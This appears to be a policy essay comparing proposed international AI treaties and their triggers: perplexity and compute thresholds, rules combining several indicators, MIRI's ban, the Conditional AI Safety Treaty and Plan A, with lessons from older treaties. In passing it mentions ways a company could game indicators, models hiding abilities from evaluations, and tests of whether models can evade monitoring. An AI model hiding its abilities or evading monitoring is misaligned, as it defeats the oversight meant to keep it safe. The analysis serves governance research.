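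Kaplan also argues that a limit would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another of Anthropic's objections, that companies could find better training methods while they waited and then advance quickly once the limit rose.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much a perplexity limit would slow progress, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall. If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, a perplexity limit could at most halve the pace of progress, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75% of the normal pace.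 Three years of progress would then take about six. That delay might be useful, but it is much less than a pause, and companies might shorten it by putting all their effort into later training.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Models split text into pieces of different sizes, and shorter pieces are often easier to guess, so a treaty would have to measure uncertainty per character or per byte. Each company also currently uses its own data. Ivanov points out that companies could cheat, since a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Inspectors would notice that, but a company might find subtler ways to raise its model's perplexity.

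In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A trigger based on perplexity alone would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Drafters would have to make that kind of prediction to set a limit.

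Kaplan's evidence rules out using perplexity alone, but Pachocki's limits would use perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would use a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. The two proposals are compatible, and perplexity could replace or supplement the compute threshold in either.

### Requiring one sign or two

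The candidates fail for different reasons, so a treaty can use one to cover for another.

| Indicator | Can outsiders verify it? | Is it early? | Main way to game it | Does it keep its meaning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared AGI | Only by a panel's judgement | Depends on the definition | Dispute the definition | No |
| Training compute | Yes, with company records | Yes, before training | Shift computing to inference | No, it loosens every year |
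| Perplexity | Yes, with access to the model | Yes, after pretraining | Raise the score artificially | Partly |
| Capability evaluation | Yes, with access to the model | Yes, if the level is low enough | Hide the ability | Only with new tests |
| AI's share of AI research | Only from inside the company | Yes | Choose a favourable unit | Fairly well |
| Serious incident | Usually, if the harm is public | Often not | Conceal it | Yes |

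Sarma and colleagues think several imperfect signals matter more than any single definitive one. How well the signals work together depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a treaty uses three indicators over some period. Each has a 20% chance of missing a real danger and a 10% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The table compares the results when their errors are independent with the results when, half the time, a common cause makes all three give the same reading.

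| The duty begins when | Miss, independent | False alarm, independent | Miss, partly shared | False alarm, partly shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One indicator is used alone | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three is met | 0.8% | 27% | 10% | 19% |
| Any two of three are met | 10% | 2.8% | 15% | 6.4% |
| All three are met | 49% | 0.1% | 34% | 5.1% |

A trigger that requires any two of three indicators is better on both counts than one that relies on a single indicator. Shared errors remove much of the benefit, so drafters should choose indicators with different weaknesses. Training compute and perplexity would make a poor pair, since neither measures the extra computation a model does at inference. Three indicators that all rely on a company's own records would also be a poor set, because a dishonest company could falsify all of them.

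The rule also affects how much a company has to hide in order to cheat. Suppose its system would meet all three conditions. If one condition is enough to trigger the duty, the company has to suppress all three readings to avoid it. If the duty requires two conditions, the company has to suppress two readings, and if it requires all three, only one.

Frequent checks raise the risk of false alarms. If a panel read one indicator every quarter, and each reading had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm within three years would be 72%. The panel could require the same result twice before ordering a pause, but this would delay its response.

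Whether a duty should begin after any one of three signs or only after any two depends on the duty. Suppose the signs err independently and limits work as soon as they begin. For someone who puts the chance of danger at 60%, the one-sign rule is then better if the loss from that danger would be more than 2.7 times the cost of the duty. For someone who puts the chance at 10%, the loss would have to be about 24 times the cost. These two people may well disagree about a pause, but both could accept a treaty that requires inspections after any one sign, including a single serious incident, and a pause only after two.

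## The proposed treaties and the timelines they assume

Most published proposals for an AI treaty start from a threshold for training compute, but they disagree about what should happen when a developer exceeds it. Some would send in inspectors, and others would ban the model. One would let the permitted level of AI ability rise at a pace agreed between the United States and China. Each approach suits some AGI arrival dates better than others.

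### If-then commitments

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked AI companies to make "if-then commitments". A company would name dangerous abilities in advance and state which safety measures it would take if its models had them. They also asked governments for rules that tighten automatically if AI advances quickly and relax if progress slows. With such rules, legislators would not have to pick a forecast.

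At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to decide what level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards couldn't keep the risk below that level. Each company also judged its own results and could rewrite the promise afterwards. Anthropic's similar pledge from 2023 lasted less than three years. A law is harder to rewrite, but one country's law doesn't bind a rival's companies, so some people want to put the same kind of commitment in a treaty.

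### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, has published two versions of such a treaty. In the first, which Otto Barten described in Time, countries would halt unsafe training when AI came too close to escaping human control. A developer could continue if it showed a regulator that the risk was below, for example, 0.002% a year, a figure Barten takes from nuclear reactors. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the known failure rates of its parts, but nobody has such figures for an AI system. To show a risk that low from experience alone, with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 150,000 years of operation across all its systems without a loss of control, so in practice the exemption would depend on the regulator's judgement.

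The second version, by Scholefield and colleagues, adds an earlier step. Once a model's training compute passed a threshold, AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would examine it repeatedly during development, with access to its internal workings. The institutes would set and revise the threshold. Private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to ensure that development stopped. The rules would ideally cover military models, and unlike several rival proposals, they make no exception for a joint international laboratory. The rules include no procedure for ending a pause, so a developer would presumably have to satisfy the same institutes to resume.

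Those institutes would belong to rival governments. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so each side would have to accept the other's results. When they wrote in 2025, China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that did some of an institute's work.

Barten argues that a conditional treaty makes sense when the arrival date of AGI is unknown. The missing pieces of AGI may take a long time to find, so many people would reject a general pause now. But a breakthrough as large as the transformer might lead to AGI within a few months of training, so the rules have to exist beforehand. The possibility of such a sudden jump also exposes a weakness in the treaty. If one training run can take AI from harmless to AGI, institutes that wait for signs of danger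 may never see any. The treaty can handle an early or a late date as long as AI becomes dangerous gradually.

### How much compute is too much

Scholefield and colleagues leave their own threshold blank, but they collected thresholds from proposals by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil; Tolga Bilge; Robert Trager and colleagues; and the campaign group PauseAI. The table adds two thresholds from the draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The last column shows roughly how many Nvidia H100 chips would reach each total in 30 days at 40% of their theoretical speed.

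| Training compute (FLOP) | Proposal | What begins above this line | H100 chips needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil | International regulation | 1 |
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | 10 |
| 10^23 | Bilge | Development only in a joint international laboratory | 100 |
| 10^24 | Trager and colleagues | Regulation, with licences for developers | 1,000 |
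| 10^24 | Miotti and Wasil, in a separate proposal | Development only in a multinational consortium | 1,000 |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | A ban | 1,000 |
| 10^25 | PauseAI | International regulation | 10,000 |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | Bilge | A ban | 24,000 |

The thresholds for regulation alone differ by a factor of 10,000. Inspectors can find a building that holds 10,000 chips fairly easily, but they can't visit every office that owns a single chip. The threshold is a poor guide to how strict a proposal is, since at 10^24 FLOP one group would license the work and another would forbid it.

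### A ban from the first day

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. The agreement they propose has no trigger and would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP from the day it took effect. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 used four times that much compute and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used five times as much. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

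They give several reasons for not waiting. Nobody can reliably predict how much training produces a dangerous ability, so a trigger might come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires more invasive inspections. Delay also lets chips spread and gives states time to build secret data centres.

MIRI's supporters have drafted two ways of running the ban. Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of the United States and China, because fewer members can change the rules faster. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes an agency with a 15-member council that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, with one vote each and no veto. The agency's head could change a compute limit immediately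 in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless a majority of the council approved it. Exemptions for uses such as medicine would need a two-thirds vote. The draft also limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, so companies couldn't improve them with unlimited reinforcement learning.

Both drafts require owners to put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of its theoretical speed, a cluster at this limit would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But if better methods kept cutting the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, the same cluster five years from now could take about a week to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP today.

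The agreement therefore restricts research on better methods too. Scher and colleagues admit that this is controversial and normally a bad idea. They think the restriction is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

The ban has no end date. Governments might lift it once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades.

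They cite experts whose median dates for automated AI research run from 2028 to 2033, but their case depends more on the size of the possible loss than on a date. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the ban. Someone who accepted that argument could support the ban while expecting AGI in 2045, though the downsides of waiting would be far greater. They acknowledge that governments won't adopt the ban soon, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency.

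### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends a slowdown instead of a ban. It is the group's proposal for what governments should do, called Plan A, not a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 with a deal and in 2030 without one. Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

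Political events trigger Plan A, rather than a test result. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, its authors expect AI to dominate the 2028 US presidential election and a new policy to follow in 2029. The table gives the later steps, which come mainly from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* and *A short summary of AI 2040*.

| Date in the scenario | What happens | What must be true before the next step |
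| --- | --- | --- |
| 2029 | The United States and China make a deal, declare their chips and halt new training | Each can see how the other uses nearly all of its chips |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes under a ceiling on ability, which both countries raise at the same rate | AI reaches the level of the best human experts |
| Mid-2030s | The ceiling stops rising, and AI systems at that level work on alignment | People are very certain that the systems are aligned |
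| About 2040 | People give AI the final say over matters such as nuclear launch, and superintelligence follows | |

The ceiling is set at that level because, in the scenario without a deal, AI goes from matching top experts to superintelligence in only two months. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a podcast interview, Daniel Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

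The authors have some sympathy for a full shutdown but doubt that it would last. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for about thirty years, and the Iran nuclear deal fell apart much sooner. They also expect inspectors to miss about 1.5% of existing chips and estimate that a secret project using those chips would take more than a decade to become dangerous, though *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about secret projects. They conclude that the deal has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

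To deter cheating, each country would build its new data centres where the other could destroy them, America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the deal collapsed, both would lose the computing power they had added since signing it. The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do.

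### Objections to Plan A

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, warns that the plan holds back software while chips accumulate. Total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a takeoff, a runaway period of AI-led research, about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, a takeoff that would once have lasted a year would take two weeks, and in 2040 it would take less than a day.

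Plan A then depends on the threat to destroy data centres, and Davidson doubts that a government would carry it out. Fear of retaliation keeps a nuclear power from attacking, but under Plan A a country that caught its rival cheating would have to attack, knowing that it would lose its own data centres in return. By the late 2030s that could mean losing most of its economy. Davidson would rather limit chips first and let software improve slowly, because a government can add chips later far more easily than it can persuade anyone to scrap them. This is a good argument for changing the order of the steps, but it matters less to people who think a takeoff without any deal would almost certainly end in disaster.

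The plan also lacks a rule for settling disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* cites a scene set in 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents threaten each other until they agree. Governments usually sign agreements to avoid that kind of bargaining, and they would want to know the procedure before placing their data centres within a rival's reach. Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better idea, and still considered the plan better than no deal. That may be true, but governments will be less willing to sign a treaty that doesn't specify who settles disputes.

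According to the same essay, China would probably not feel a need for the deal. The essay puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, robots and electricity. Kokotajlo agreed that China would have less reason to sign if it expected to catch up, but thought the United States would then have more reason to sign.

The journalist Timothy Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, rejects the plan's premises because he finds near-omnipotent AI so implausible that it is hard to know where to begin. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that the plan would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development.

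### What the ozone treaty and the test ban teach

Drafters can copy many of the procedures they need from older treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its parties can tighten the limit on a listed chemical without ratifying anything new. If they can't reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change binds all parties about six months later. The original protocol only required parties to halve their use of the main chemicals, CFCs. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

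An AI treaty that used the Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening limits could lower a compute threshold every year. Some states would object to limits that others can tighten, but every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol on those terms. Industry could make substitutes for CFCs, which helped, but a company that must stop training larger models has no obvious substitute.

The quick procedure applies only to chemicals already on the list. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A treaty that limited only training compute would have the same problem if perplexity or inference became the better measure, so drafters should list those alternatives from the start, even if they set no limits on them yet.

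The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how a treaty's conditions for taking effect can keep it out of force. States adopted it in 1996, but it takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, are not currently among its ratifiers, so the treaty is still not in force after thirty years. Its monitoring stations operate anyway and have detected North Korea's tests, but nobody can demand the on-site inspections it provides for.

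The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven ratifications to enter into force, from countries that together used two thirds of the chemicals it controlled. If the same rule were applied to AI computing power, the United States and ten small countries could bring a treaty into force without China, because Davidson gives the United States 80% of the world's total before the deal in Plan A, and China 8%. Drafters would probably have to name both powers as required members. That would give each a veto, which is still much better than having 44 vetoes.

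The table applies the pace of past negotiations to AI talks that begin in January 2027.

| Precedent | Time to an agreed text | Time until in force | AI treaty agreed | AI treaty in force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol, from the start of its own talks | 9 months | 2 years | autumn 2027 | early 2029 |
| Montreal Protocol, from the first ozone talks in 1982 | almost 6 years | 7 years | autumn 2032 | early 2034 |
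| Test-ban treaty | almost 3 years | more than 30 years | autumn 2029 | after 2056 |
| First START treaty | 9 years | 12 years | 2036 | 2039 |

The top row understates how long the Montreal Protocol took, because negotiators had already spent several years on an ozone convention. AI has no such convention to which limits could be added. Sufficiently frightened governments could move faster than any of these precedents, but planners shouldn't count on it.

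### AGI in 2029 and AGI in 2037

None of the four proposals works well for both an early and a late AGI. Suppose that talks begin in January 2027 and that, without a treaty, a company would build the first AGI in mid-2029. Even at the pace in the top row, a treaty would take effect only a few months before that date.

The conditional treaty would give the safety institutes those months to set a threshold, agree on tests and examine models that companies were already training. A single serious dispute between the American and Chinese institutes could use up all of that time.

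MIRI's ban would start after companies had built models close to AGI. Its limit on further training would hold those models back somewhat, but the draft does little to restrict their use. Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but it gets weaker with each generation of models that companies finish before governments adopt it.

Plan A is meant for roughly this case, but it starts late. The equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to develop, so engineers would have to begin by 2027 for inspectors to use it in 2029. In November the group's latest update gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts before 2028, at least a year before the deal in the plan's scenario. If AI advances that fast, the deal would have to begin under the present US administration.

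Companies could make if-then commitments without waiting for a treaty to be negotiated. But they would reach their red lines with competitors close behind, the situation in which Anthropic gave up its pledge.

If AGI instead arrives in mid-2037, the treaties would have time to take effect but would have to remain workable until then. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability fell only 1.7-fold a year, much more slowly than it has recently. By mid-2037 it would have fallen about 260-fold, so a model that now takes 1,000 chips running for a month to train would take about four. The conditional treaty's institutes could keep lowering their threshold, but they would end up searching ordinary offices. The treaty otherwise does well in this case, because the institutes would have ten years to improve their tests without anyone having to pause in the meantime.

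MIRI's restrictions on research would prevent much of that loosening, but governments would have to forbid larger models and monitor thousands of scientists for a decade, while sceptics correctly said that AGI had been far off. The ban would probably lose political support before it failed technically. Its supporters could fairly answer that nobody had known when AGI would arrive, and that alignment researchers had needed the time.

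Plan A's ceiling would have no effect until 2037, because no model would reach it before then. Meanwhile, each power would have put valuable data centres within its rival's reach, without the enormous economic growth that is supposed to keep both in the deal. *A short summary of AI 2040* and a reader of Astral Codex Ten both complain that the project says little about slower progress. Davidson's objection would also be stronger, since chips would have accumulated for eight years before AI could exploit them. One contributor to the project, commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement, prefers to restrict the supply of chips and let methods improve, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That version would work better than Plan A if progress were slow.

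If-then commitments would be the least burdensome option, but companies would have to keep them for more than a decade. A legislature could help by writing them into law while no company is near the threshold that triggers them and few have a reason to oppose the law.

### Washington and Beijing in December 2026

Neither government has endorsed anything close to these proposals. President Trump said in early November that he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

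China has shown more interest in international institutions, though not in limits of this kind. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation to help countries coordinate rules and share the technology, but the proposal did not limit what models may do.

The leaders of the United States and China have made one narrow commitment about AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Recent contacts have been less friendly. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of using the outputs of American models on an industrial scale to train their own. Reuters reports that at talks in July, Chinese officials had defended this as a standard technique.

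A formal treaty would also need approval from two thirds of the US Senate, which rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999. Kokotajlo now suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Matching national laws would avoid that vote, and he argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies build on American progress.

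The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would give the government some of the powers this requires. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Those limits would resemble Plan A's moving ceiling but apply only to companies under American law. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027 and Trump signed it, they would begin in July 2028, about a year before AGI in the early case. Plan A says AI may already match top experts before July 2028.
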